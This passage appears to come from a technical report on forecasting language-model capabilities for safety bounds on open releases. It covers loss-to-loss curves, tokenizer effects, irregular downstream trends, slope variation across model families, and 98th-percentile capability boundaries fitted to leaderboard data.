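- When they changed the pretraining data, architecture and tokenizer stayed the same. The datasets were FineWeb-Edu, another web collection called C4, and versions of the Pile, a mixed collection that includes books, papers and code.
- When they changed the tokenizer, data and architecture stayed the same.
- When they changed the architecture, data and tokenizer stayed the same.

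They did not have models for every combination. In their own models, they also varied size, the length of text a model processes at once, and the training algorithm's settings.

Changing the data shifted the curves substantially. The area between the original and changed curves, measured over a range of two bits per byte, was 0.22. Changing the architecture, size, text length or training settings each gave an area of 0.02, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01.

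Public models trained on the original Pile lay on a slightly different curve from those trained on a deduplicated version, which had repeated documents removed. Even cleaning a dataset can therefore count as a change of data, and the dataset's name is not enough to tell which curve a model will follow.

One exception was a group of public Llama models that the creators of FineWeb had trained to compare datasets. These models deviated clearly from the curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for their own models, although data and architecture matched. The public models use weight tying, which means the same parameters represent tokens at the input and at the output. The researchers suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it. If they are right, a design detail that few analysts would check can move a model family off its expected curve.

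Differences between architectures are also easier to see on single tests than in the averages. The following models have about 420 million parameters each and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. The second column gives the average loss on five general text collections, and the other figures are losses on the correct answers.

| Model and training data | General text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
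|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| Mamba, Pile | 3.41 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| Llama, Pile | 3.41 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

On HellaSwag the two architectures give almost identical results. On MMLU the pretraining data matters far more than the architecture. The exact MMLU figures are unstable, though, since the FineWeb-Edu models with about 50 million fewer parameters had losses more than one unit higher.

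ARC-Easy is the exception. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on that kind of text, yet Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 lower. Switching Llama's training data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 changed its ARC-Easy loss by only slightly more, 0.52. In the next smaller pair of FineWeb-Edu models, Mamba's loss was also lower, by 0.36. Architecture had little effect on average, but a developer who needs a bound for one hazard-related test can't assume the effect on that test is small.

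Mayilvahanan and colleagues think another architecture is unlikely to change the curves much, because GPT, Llama and Mamba cover the main designs. But none of the models they name is a mixture-of-experts model, so applying their view to the invented release is an extrapolation.

### Bits per byte

Comparing losses across families requires a common unit, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model a harder guess each time. *Objective vs. Search* defines bits per byte as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a text, divided by the text's length in bytes (*Objective vs. Search* (2026)). A byte is the computer's storage unit for text, and a plain English letter takes up one. The calculation can also start from the loss per token:

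bits per byte = bits per token × tokens / bytes

Suppose two models each assign the same 1,000-byte text a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, a total loss of 800 bits.

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 3.2 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Loss per byte | 0.8 bits | 0.8 bits |

Model B predicts the text exactly as well as model A, but its loss per token is 25% higher because it splits the text into fewer, longer tokens. Their loss per byte is equal because the text has the same number of bytes for both models.

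The byte count has to come from the original text, because some tokenizers alter characters. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) warn against counting the bytes of decoded text in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the claim, often made by researchers, that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer, since even models that have learned nothing score differently on it. If an untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, tokenizer A, with 2¹⁵ possible tokens, takes 15 bits per token, or 3.75 bits per byte in the example. Tokenizer B, with 2¹⁷ possible tokens, takes 17 bits per token but only 3.40 bits per byte. The unit is still suitable for comparing how well two finished models predict a text, but it measures model and tokenizer together and does not remove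 any effect the tokenizer had on what the model learned.

### Tokenizer effects that remain

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only a few tokenizers, on mostly English text. Meister and colleagues trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers, keeping architecture, training data and token budget fixed in the main comparison. Changing the tokenizer affected results in all 31 training languages more than changing the random seed did, and the effect tended to be largest for languages with little training text.

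The effects on English could be tiny. When the researchers extended a tokenizer's own training text from six languages to 31, loss fell in 30 of the languages, but English loss changed by less than the random variation between runs. Leaving Chinese out of the tokenizer's training text raised Chinese loss by 0.264 bits per byte. More room in the vocabulary did not always help. Tamil's loss rose by 0.267 when the languages with the least data received the largest shares. A developer who measures loss only in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's abilities in other languages.

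Arithmetic is a harder case, because numbers make up so little of ordinary text that a model's average loss may not reflect how well it handles them. Tokenizers split numbers differently. Qwen models read one digit at a time, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing only how digits were split altered accuracy on maths tasks by about 20%.

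Other experiments also show that the way numbers are split into tokens can have a strong effect. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model learning to add six-digit numbers learned useful number patterns when the tokenizer split each number into two three-digit pieces, but none of them when most numbers were single tokens. Single tokens can work, though, if they encode the number's value. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), division scored 0.98 on a measure of numerical closeness with such an encoding, compared with 0.55 when each digit was a separate token.

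Meister also found that how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary predicted bits per byte, while accuracy on tasks was associated with how it handles digits and line breaks. Two families can therefore have the same loss on general text but differ in skill at calculation or programming. In *TokDrift* (2025), changing the spacing or renaming a variable in a program changed the output of nine coding models, even though the program's function stayed the same.

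Technical notation causes similar problems. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, then rewrote technical questions that most of the models could answer, for example by using scientific notation or diagrams. Accuracy fell by 10% with one tokenizer and by 43% with another. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 44 original technical questions. In a separate comparison of models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, robustness to rewording and reformatting improved little with size. A poor result on a chemistry test may therefore partly reflect the notation, and an outsider who rephrases the questions could get better answers from the model than the developer did.

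### Equal loss and equal capability

Loss is only a stand-in for what a model can do. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined whether models with equal loss also get equal accuracy. They trained thousands of small transformers, with 4 million to 268 million parameters, on FineWeb-Edu. The models differed in training settings and, in some experiments, also in depth, number of attention heads or the position of the normalization layers.

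On six multiple-choice tests, models with the same loss had similar accuracy regardless of these differences. Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for two transformer designs, and both followed the same trend. The trend was noisy and its shape varied between tests, so they could not always use it to predict the accuracy of a better model. On some tests, accuracy does not rise regularly.

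The work of Lourie and colleagues supports the view that architecture hardly matters, with two reservations. They took the correspondence between loss and capability from Mayilvahanan and colleagues as a working assumption, then checked it on their own models, which were all Llama variants with one tokenizer. They also say that changing the pretraining data breaks the correspondence.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues reduced the dependence on data by plotting accuracy on a test against the loss on its correct answers, instead of the loss on general text. Models trained on all six datasets then fell roughly on one curve. They could not find a reliable formula for that curve, partly because accuracy also depends on how probable the wrong answers are. For a hazard-related test, a developer could still plot the curve from the fitted families and find the new model's place on it. The correct-answer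 loss would be most informative where the model scores no better than chance, because accuracy then doesn't show how close the model is to improving.

It is uncertain whether these results extend to specialised hazards. The tests in these studies cover common sense, school science and general knowledge, and most of the models are far smaller than current releases. In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that larger models and more data steadily lowered pretraining loss, but that in some settings loss alone did not predict results on later tasks. Those models learn from chemical data, so the study does not directly test general language models, but its subject is closer to chemical hazards than HellaSwag's is.

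### The margin when loss is known

Predicting a new family's capabilities from compute involves two unknowns: how low its loss will be for a given amount of compute, and how capable it will be at a given loss. Measuring the loss removes the first unknown. The developer can do this before an open release, and anyone else can check the measurement afterwards.

How much this reduces the margin depends on the size of each part. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first part varies across families with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits and the second with 0.6. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²), or 1 logit. If the offsets are normally distributed, the margin must be 1.64 standard deviations for 95% of new families to stay below the bound.

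| Input to the prediction | Remaining standard deviation | Margin | Bound for a predicted score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.0 logits | 1.64 logits | 84% |
| Measured loss | 0.6 logits | 0.99 logits | 73% |

If the two figures were swapped, measuring loss would lower the bound only to 79%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured shifts in loss, not in logits of accuracy, so their results do not show which case is closer to reality.

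With a measured loss for the invented mixture-of-experts release, the analyst also no longer has to choose between counting active parameters and counting all of them. That choice changes the compute estimate tenfold, which moves the prediction by 2 logits at a slope of 2. The analyst must still assume that loss and capability are related in the same way in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones.

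A developer knows its own data mix but may not know exactly what went into the fitted families, and an outside analyst may know neither. Measuring loss on several kinds of text can give clues about the mix. If a model predicts biology papers much better than its loss on web pages would suggest, its developer probably used more biology text than the fitted families did, and the margin for a biological test should be larger. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that the choice of reference text can reverse which training data looks better for a task, so relying on a single text is risky.

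Small models can help more here than with an offset in compute. If size and architecture hardly affect the curve, a developer can train a few small dense models on the new data mix and apply their curve to a much larger release. A developer with no earlier models can also use checkpoints from its own training run, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. Both methods assume that the curve keeps its shape over a large extrapolation and that details such as weight tying don't shift it.

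Later training can move the model to a different curve. An outsider who continues pretraining on the same kind of text should move the model further along the old curve, so the developer can estimate the gain from the expected drop in loss. If the outsider instead uses a large collection of virology papers, the data mix changes, and the developer can no longer infer the model's virology capability from the loss measured at release. Even a developer who knows the original mix exactly then needs to fit the curve to models that have had the same further training, as with a curve based on compute.

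## The view that each new training setup must be checked afresh

The offset view assumes that a new family's scores follow a curve of the usual shape, and the data view assumes that capability keeps a regular relation to loss. Sceptics doubt that either assumption carries over from one training setup to the next. They accept that regular trends exist, but say that an analyst cannot know in advance which tests will show them, and so has to look for the trend again whenever the training data, the test or the testing procedure changes.

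If they are right, a margin that allows only for a new family's offset may be too small.

### Tasks without a regular trend

The sceptics' main evidence comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, in which Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing results. A downstream task is a test of what a model can do, as opposed to its loss in pretraining. The results came from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who had trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) and 46 tasks, and related the average share of wrong answers to loss:

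error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

Here L is the validation loss, measured on text held back from training, and the other three numbers come from the fit. Where the formula holds, plotting error against exp(−γL) gives a straight line.

Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for such a line on each task separately and found a close match on 18 of the 46, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: models got worse as their loss improved.
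- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction along the way.
- Noisy: scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: scores showed no clear direction.
- Breakthrough: scores stayed low and then rose steeply, so that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a line.

The researchers gave no numerical cut-off for a close match, so others might sort some tasks differently. The breakthrough group also counts as irregular only because the standard was a straight line. An analyst who works in logits expects an S-shaped curve, but cannot tell where the rise will begin if every model in the fit is still on the flat lower part.

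The models were also small by current standards, and some tasks without a trend might show one over a wider range. The 39% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many tests are predictable for current releases, but it does show that a developer cannot assume a regular trend on a test that nobody has examined.

### Trends that change with the setup

To compare models trained on different text, an analyst has to measure their loss on the same validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho tried web pages from C4 and code in 100 programming languages. With C4 as the validation text, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag, but with code, the C4 models appeared much better, even where their loss was higher. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better with one validation text and C4 with the other.

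A likely reason is that RedPajama includes a lot of code. A model trained on it can reach a low loss on code but be weak at other things. The models' test scores were the same in both comparisons, so a developer who predicts capability from measured loss could get two different bounds for one release.

The researchers then compared these results with those of a second project, which had trained models of up to 1 billion parameters. The projects had ten tasks in common, and on three of them the trends differed:

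- On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The first project's version offered fewer answer choices.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and scatter.
- On BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions, the second project's scores showed no trend. Its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

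Lourie, Hu and Cho also excluded a social reasoning test from their analysis because the first project's testing software contained wrong answer keys.

The two projects differed in architecture, prompts and question format, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. It also does not contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture hardly affects loss-to-loss curves, because those curves describe loss, not accuracy.

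### A margin around the wrong curve

Analysts often set a margin from the scatter of known models around the fitted curve. This works if the new model follows the same curve, but a small scatter can be misleading if it does not.

In a hypothetical example, a dozen models trained with 10²⁰ to 10²² operations score between 24% and 28% on a test with four answer choices per question. An analyst fits a nearly flat line to these scores, with a typical error of 1 percentage point. The line predicts 28% at 10²⁴ operations, and the analyst adds a margin of 2 points to get an upper bound of 30%. But models begin to solve the problems at about 10²³ operations, and the new model scores 60%, 30 points above the bound. Testing more small models would only have made the analyst more confident in the flat line.

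A margin of two logits would have raised the bound to 74% and covered the result, but the data gave no reason to choose two logits. If the model had scored 90%, even that margin would have been too small. A developer who tries to cover every possible shape ends up with a bound near 100% and cannot use it to tell a safe release from a dangerous one.

A wrong slope causes smaller prediction errors for models close in compute to the fitted ones, because the error grows with each tenfold increase in compute. To judge how serious these errors are, a developer needs to know how much slopes differ in practice.

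### Differences in slope

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated this from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They analysed 4,281 models and six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH Level 5 (difficult school mathematics), BBH (a mix of hard reasoning tasks), MuSR (reasoning in several steps) and IFEval (following instructions). They measured size by parameters, not by training compute, and fitted the rule

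score = μ + βx + Σ(u + vx) + ε

- x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, μ is the average intercept and β is the average slope.
- u is a random intercept. It describes how far a group of models or scores starts above or below the average.
- v is a random slope. It describes how much faster or slower than average that group improves with size.
- ε is the scatter that remains.

The sum runs over groups defined by benchmark, architecture (here, the base design and its generation), contributor (roughly, the account that submitted the model) and deployment type (such as base or chat), and over combinations of these. "Random" means that the researchers treat each group's value as a draw from a normal distribution and estimate the width of that distribution. Under the strict offset view, every v is zero, as in Sloth with its shared slopes.

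The slopes turned out to vary almost as much as they averaged, with a standard deviation equal to 94% of β. Under the normal distribution that the rule assumes, about one slope in seven would be negative and another one in seven would be more than twice the average. Hardy and colleagues summarize this as a reliability:

reliability = β² / (β² + variance of the slopes) = 0.53

A value of 1 would mean that every group had the same slope. The table shows where the differences came from.

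| Source | Share of variation in scores | Share of variation in slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 46% | 30% |
| Contributor | 8% | 17% |
| Architecture | 6% | 13% |
| Deployment type | 1% | 3% |
| Combinations of these | 27% | 37% |
| Unexplained | 11% | – |

When the researchers left size out of the rule, contributor accounted for 9% of the variation in scores and architecture for 4%. Contributor still accounted for more than architecture when they defined the groups more broadly or narrowly. Model size accounts for about 40% of all variation if groups can have different slopes. That share overlaps with the shares in the table, so the figures cannot be added together. The average trend alone accounts for only 13.5%, by the researchers' calculation.

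The large share for contributors is only weak evidence that the training recipe matters more than the design of the network, because the contributor label also captures how well people document their models and whether they later withdraw them. The data are observational and come from one leaderboard. Some of the variation in slopes may also reflect differences in the amount of training text, which the rule would account for if it used compute instead of parameters.

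### Why one slope can have a reliability of 0.53 and another 0.97

Hardy and colleagues also analysed the answers to individual questions. They modelled the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)

where σ is the standard S-shaped curve, g is the model's general ability, sₖ is an ability specific to benchmark k, b is the difficulty of the question, and the two a values are weights. They then estimated how each ability changes with model size, after allowing for contributor and deployment type.

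| Ability | Reliability of its slope |
|---|---|
| General | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.57 |
| Specific to IFEval | 0.39 |
| Specific to GPQA | 0.20 |
| Specific to MATH Level 5 | 0.18 |
| Specific to MuSR | 0.07 |
| Specific to BBH | 0.05 |

The slopes of 0.53 and 0.97 can both be correct. The 0.53 slope is for raw scores, which combine general ability with whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, while the 0.97 slope is only for what the benchmarks have in common, because in the model the specific abilities account for the peculiarities.

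The two calculations also measure instability differently. For raw scores, it is the difference in slope between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. For general ability, the researchers calculate it from 500 random selections of test questions, according to the paper's appendix. A reliability of 0.97 therefore means that they found nearly the same slope whichever questions they drew. They also describe this figure as stability across contributors, but their published code gives each contributor a separate intercept but not a separate slope. The 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that a new family will improve with size at the usual rate.

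For a single hazardous task, the developer needs the slope of that test's score in the new family, so the reliability of 0.53 is the closer guide. That figure is somewhat too low because it includes differences between benchmarks, and the developer has already chosen the test. If the chosen test has an average slope, removing the benchmarks' 30% share of the variance leaves a standard deviation of 79% of the average slope and a reliability of about 0.62.

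General ability is a more useful predictor if the hazardous task depends mostly on it. The developer can check this in the fitted families by measuring how well a general score predicts the score on the hazard-related test. If it predicts poorly, the test probably requires a specific skill. Four of the six specific abilities on the leaderboard had slope reliabilities of 0.20 or less.

### Thousands of entries from a few base models

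Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries on a leaderboard of over 4,000 are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so it offers less evidence about slopes and offsets than its size suggests. Treating the entries as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and gives the most popular families too much influence.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how large the effect can be. If n entries fall into equal groups of m, and two entries from the same group have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about the average as

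n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent entries. Suppose 4,000 entries come from 40 base models, with 100 versions of each and a correlation of 0.8. They are then worth about 50 independent entries, and an analyst who ignores the grouping will report a standard error about nine times too small.

Hardy and colleagues reduce this problem by including groups in their rules. A developer setting a margin for a new family has to do the same, because 100 versions of one Llama model provide only one example of how far a family can deviate from the trend. In the invented case, the evidence on differences between families consists of 40 examples, however many entries the leaderboard lists.

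### Smoother measures of ability

One reply to the sceptics is that much of the irregularity comes from measuring accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace part of the problem to the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 40%, but also raises that of one wrong answer from 25% to 45%, it gets wrong a question that the smaller model got right.

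Loss on the correct answer avoids this jump. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* therefore predicts the loss on the task first, then uses that loss to predict accuracy. It fits both steps to small models and applies them to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. This method helps most when the test has a fixed set of answers, unlike planning a laboratory procedure, which has many acceptable ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that many tasks have no fixed set of answers, and that a smooth task loss may still not follow the performance people care about.

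A newer method makes the test easier until small models can solve some of it. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. They then fit one rule to all levels of help:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help. F is the lowest possible score, and B and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. Setting H to zero gives the prediction for the original test.

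The researchers tested this method on Delphi, a family whose models scored close to zero on GSM8K until they reached 10²² training operations. Using results only from models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve missed by 13 percentage points. The abstract calls this miss an underestimate, but a figure caption describes the ordinary curve as too high. Across several families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

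All these predictions used smaller models from the same family, so they are not evidence that a curve carries over to a new family. A new developer can still use the same approach to check the curve's shape with its own small models. The Delphi result also relied on a stronger model with the same vocabulary, which may not exist for a family with a new tokenizer. Showing parts of a solution avoids the need for a stronger model, but for a hazard-related test, someone has to write out the dangerous solutions.

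*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues more directly that accuracy itself is predictable. In its experiments, a rule with two fitted numbers accurately described how accuracy rises with training compute for models with up to 17 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed. This is good evidence that trends are regular within one carefully controlled recipe, which most sceptics would accept.

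In later work, Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning can hide a regular trend in loss. They saw no trend when they tried only four combinations of training settings for each model size, but it was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

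Poor tuning can mislead developers who estimate a family's offset from a small model in that family. The small model will score too low, while equally careless tuning may lower the larger release's score much less. The estimated offset and the bound based on it will then be too low.

### Averages over many tasks

Averaging across tasks also reduces irregularity. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using experiments that took one-twentieth of the compute. They acknowledged that single tasks can be hard to predict. If the predictions for 17 tasks were each off by about 5 points, independently of one another, their average would be off by about 1.2 points.

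The 17 tasks were also easier to predict than most, because Gadre and colleagues chose tasks on which at least one small model had scored 10 points above chance. An average is of little use if the danger comes from one skill. Averaging is safer when all the tests measure the same hazard, for instance several sets of questions about one laboratory technique.

### Predictions from more than compute

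Hu and Lourie also helped develop a method that responds to their own criticism. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuNeu, a small neural network trained to predict how a model's accuracy will change during pretraining. NeuNeu does not assume that accuracy follows a particular curve. Its inputs are the model's accuracy so far, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of text. It uses the separate probabilities because two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well.

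The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 pretraining runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with results on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run's accuracy history, NeuNeu predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves that predict accuracy from loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from the flexible network and the accuracy history, and about 10% from the separate token probabilities.

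The new runs included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure transformer. On these two families, the error of the S-shaped curves was about four times as high as on repeat runs of familiar models. This supports the sceptics' warning about applying a fixed curve to a new setup. NeuNeu's accuracy also varied by task, with an average error of 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ.

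NeuNeu also gives a range for each prediction. These ranges were meant to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%. If the misses were evenly divided above and below, about 11% of scores were above the range, close to the intended 10%. Coverage for the two new families could be lower than the overall figure. The misses may also have been unevenly divided, so a developer who wants an upper bound needs to count the scores above the range separately.

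NeuNeu cannot set a bound before training begins, because it needs data from the first fifth of the run. A developer could use it during training to notice that a hazardous skill is developing faster than expected. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, in which the model chooses from given answers, and only on pretraining, not fine-tuning.

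## The view that a bound should follow the best models at each level of compute

Developers usually predict a typical score from compute or loss, then add a margin. An analyst can instead use thousands of existing models to estimate how high the best ones score at each level of compute. The resulting curve already includes the gains from efficient families, good data and skilled fine-tuning, because the best models had those advantages.

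Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, call this curve a capability boundary. They wrote mainly for developers who want to know what capabilities to expect from a given compute budget. The curve could also serve as the stated bound for an open release, but only if it stays above later models, including those from new families.

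### Aiming at the 98th percentile

The boundary is the 98th percentile of scores at a given level of compute, so 98 out of 100 models should score at or below it. The scores come from post-trained models, meaning models trained further after pretraining. Compute is the amount used to pretrain the base model, so all versions of one base model have the same compute.

An ordinary fit treats errors in both directions alike and runs through the middle of the scores. Quantile regression, the standard method for estimating a percentile, uses an uneven penalty called the pinball loss:

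- τ · (y − q) if the score y is above the bound q
- (1 − τ) · (q − y) if the score is at or below the bound

Here τ is the desired percentile as a fraction. At τ = 0.98, each point by which the bound is too low counts 49 times as much as each point by which it is too high.

Suppose five models with the same compute score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 80%, and an analyst wants to estimate the 75th percentile. Each percentage point by which the estimate is below a model's score adds 0.75 to the loss, and each point above adds 0.25.

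| Bound | Cost of scores above it | Cost of scores below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 45 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 60% | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 80% | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The best bound is 50%. It would still be 50% if the top model scored 95%, because raising the bound by one point would reduce the penalty by 0.75 for that model and increase it by 0.25 for each of the other four.

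Zhang and colleagues want a bound that resists single extreme results. They also note that the highest score tends to rise simply because people test more models. In one extreme case, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best versions of the same base model reached 36% and 8%. Leaked questions or training aimed narrowly at a benchmark can produce scores this high, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause in this case.

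A developer setting a safety bound can ignore the spike if the model memorized answers, but not if someone found an unusually effective way to train a narrow skill, because a malicious user needs only one model trained that way.

### The boundary at 10²⁴ operations

The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lower end of the curve and y₀ + L is the upper end. β cannot be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute rises. The curve can level off below 100%, which is a risk for an upper bound: if all the best models in the fit share a weakness, the curve may flatten near their score and leave no room for a model without it.

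Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hardy and colleagues also analysed. An outside reproduction of Zhang and colleagues' study recomputed the results from the released scores. One part of it, *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy*, matches the published boundary to within 0.05 percentage points and also fits the median for comparison. The last column below gives the distance between the boundary and the median in logits.

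| Benchmark | Median | 98th percentile | Distance in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.5% | 42.4% | 0.5 |
| MuSR | 42.0% | 53.5% | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.8% | 56.3% | 0.6 |
| BBH | 55.1% | 70.0% | 0.6 |
| IFEval | 53.8% | 82.8% | 1.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 20.6% | 53.9% | 1.5 |

The distance from the median to the 98th percentile is in effect a margin, and it is three times as large for mathematics as for GPQA. If a developer added GPQA's margin of 0.5 logits to the median for mathematics, the bound would be 30%, far below the 98th percentile of 54%.

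Much of the difference comes from post-training. On IFEval and MATH Level 5, base models score far below the boundary, and post-training raises their scores a lot. On the other four tests, it raises them much less. Base models' scores also rise less regularly with compute. Between neighbouring levels of compute, the base model with more compute scored lower in 27% to 36% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the upper edge of the post-trained scores fell in only 5% or 6%.

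Only 3,663 of the 4,576 leaderboard entries had the data needed to estimate compute. Few of these models used more than 10²⁴ operations, and the largest used about 10²⁵, so the boundary is less certain at the upper end, where a developer of a large model needs it.

### Predictions for the next three months

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasts by dividing the leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next one. They compared periods only where the ranges of compute overlapped, so these tests give no evidence about extending the curve to larger models.

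The S-shaped curve did about as well as a more flexible rising curve. The share of later models below the S-shaped curve differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the flexible curve and 3.6 for a single bound that ignored compute. *Post-training capability boundaries are modeled as sigmoid functions of log10(FLOPs)*, another part of the reproduction, confirms that the two curves were practically tied on pinball loss.

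The results differed sharply between benchmarks. The following table shows the share of later models that scored above the boundary, where the intended share is 2%. The shares are based on the coverage errors in *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*, from the same reproduction.

| Benchmark | First test | Second test | Third test | All later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
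| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| MuSR | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| BBH | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| IFEval | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| MATH Level 5 | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

The boundary was slightly too high on four benchmarks. On IFEval it was much too low at first but held up by the third test, and on mathematics it was too low every time. When the reproduction shuffled the models randomly among the periods, most of the difference between the two groups of benchmarks disappeared, so the cause was a change over time rather than a poor fit. Better training, leaked questions or a shift in which model families people submitted may explain that change.

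At some levels of compute, the share of models above the boundary was higher than 4.8%. In the third mathematics test, 17.5% of the models with between 2.9 and 3.7 × 10²³ operations scored above it, as did 9% of those with between 1.6 and 3.5 × 10²⁴. The second range includes the invented mixture-of-experts release if the analyst counts only its active parameters. A developer who relies on an average coverage rate can therefore miss a failure at the compute of the planned release.

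The same base models also recur across periods. Llama 3 8B alone accounted for 167, 113, 156 and 197 entries in the four periods. The tests therefore largely measured whether three more months of post-training could raise familiar base models above the old boundary, which is easier to predict than how a family with different pretraining will score.

### New models from old and new families

Zhang and colleagues then used the leaderboard's testing procedure to evaluate about 2,400 open-weight models that were not on it. They chose popular models from Hugging Face and added recent releases from well-known laboratories. Some were older models missing from the leaderboard, and others came out between its retirement in March 2025 and the end of that year.

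Most of these models seem to belong to old families. A breakdown of 1,346 of them includes 143 versions of Mistral 7B v0.3 and 124 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 171 in total of the three new base models it names, from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3. The researchers fitted a second boundary to the new models from old families and compared it with the boundary from the leaderboard's last period. Because the base models were already known, this comparison mainly measures progress in post-training. The earlier boundary stayed above the best scores, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

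The new families are the closer test of how well the old boundary would hold for an unseen release. They include Qwen3, Gemma 3, SmolLM3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as well as recent Olmo, Nemotron and OpenThinker models. Zhang and colleagues plot them separately against that boundary and reach the same overall finding as for the old families, but they don't give a separate coverage rate for either group.

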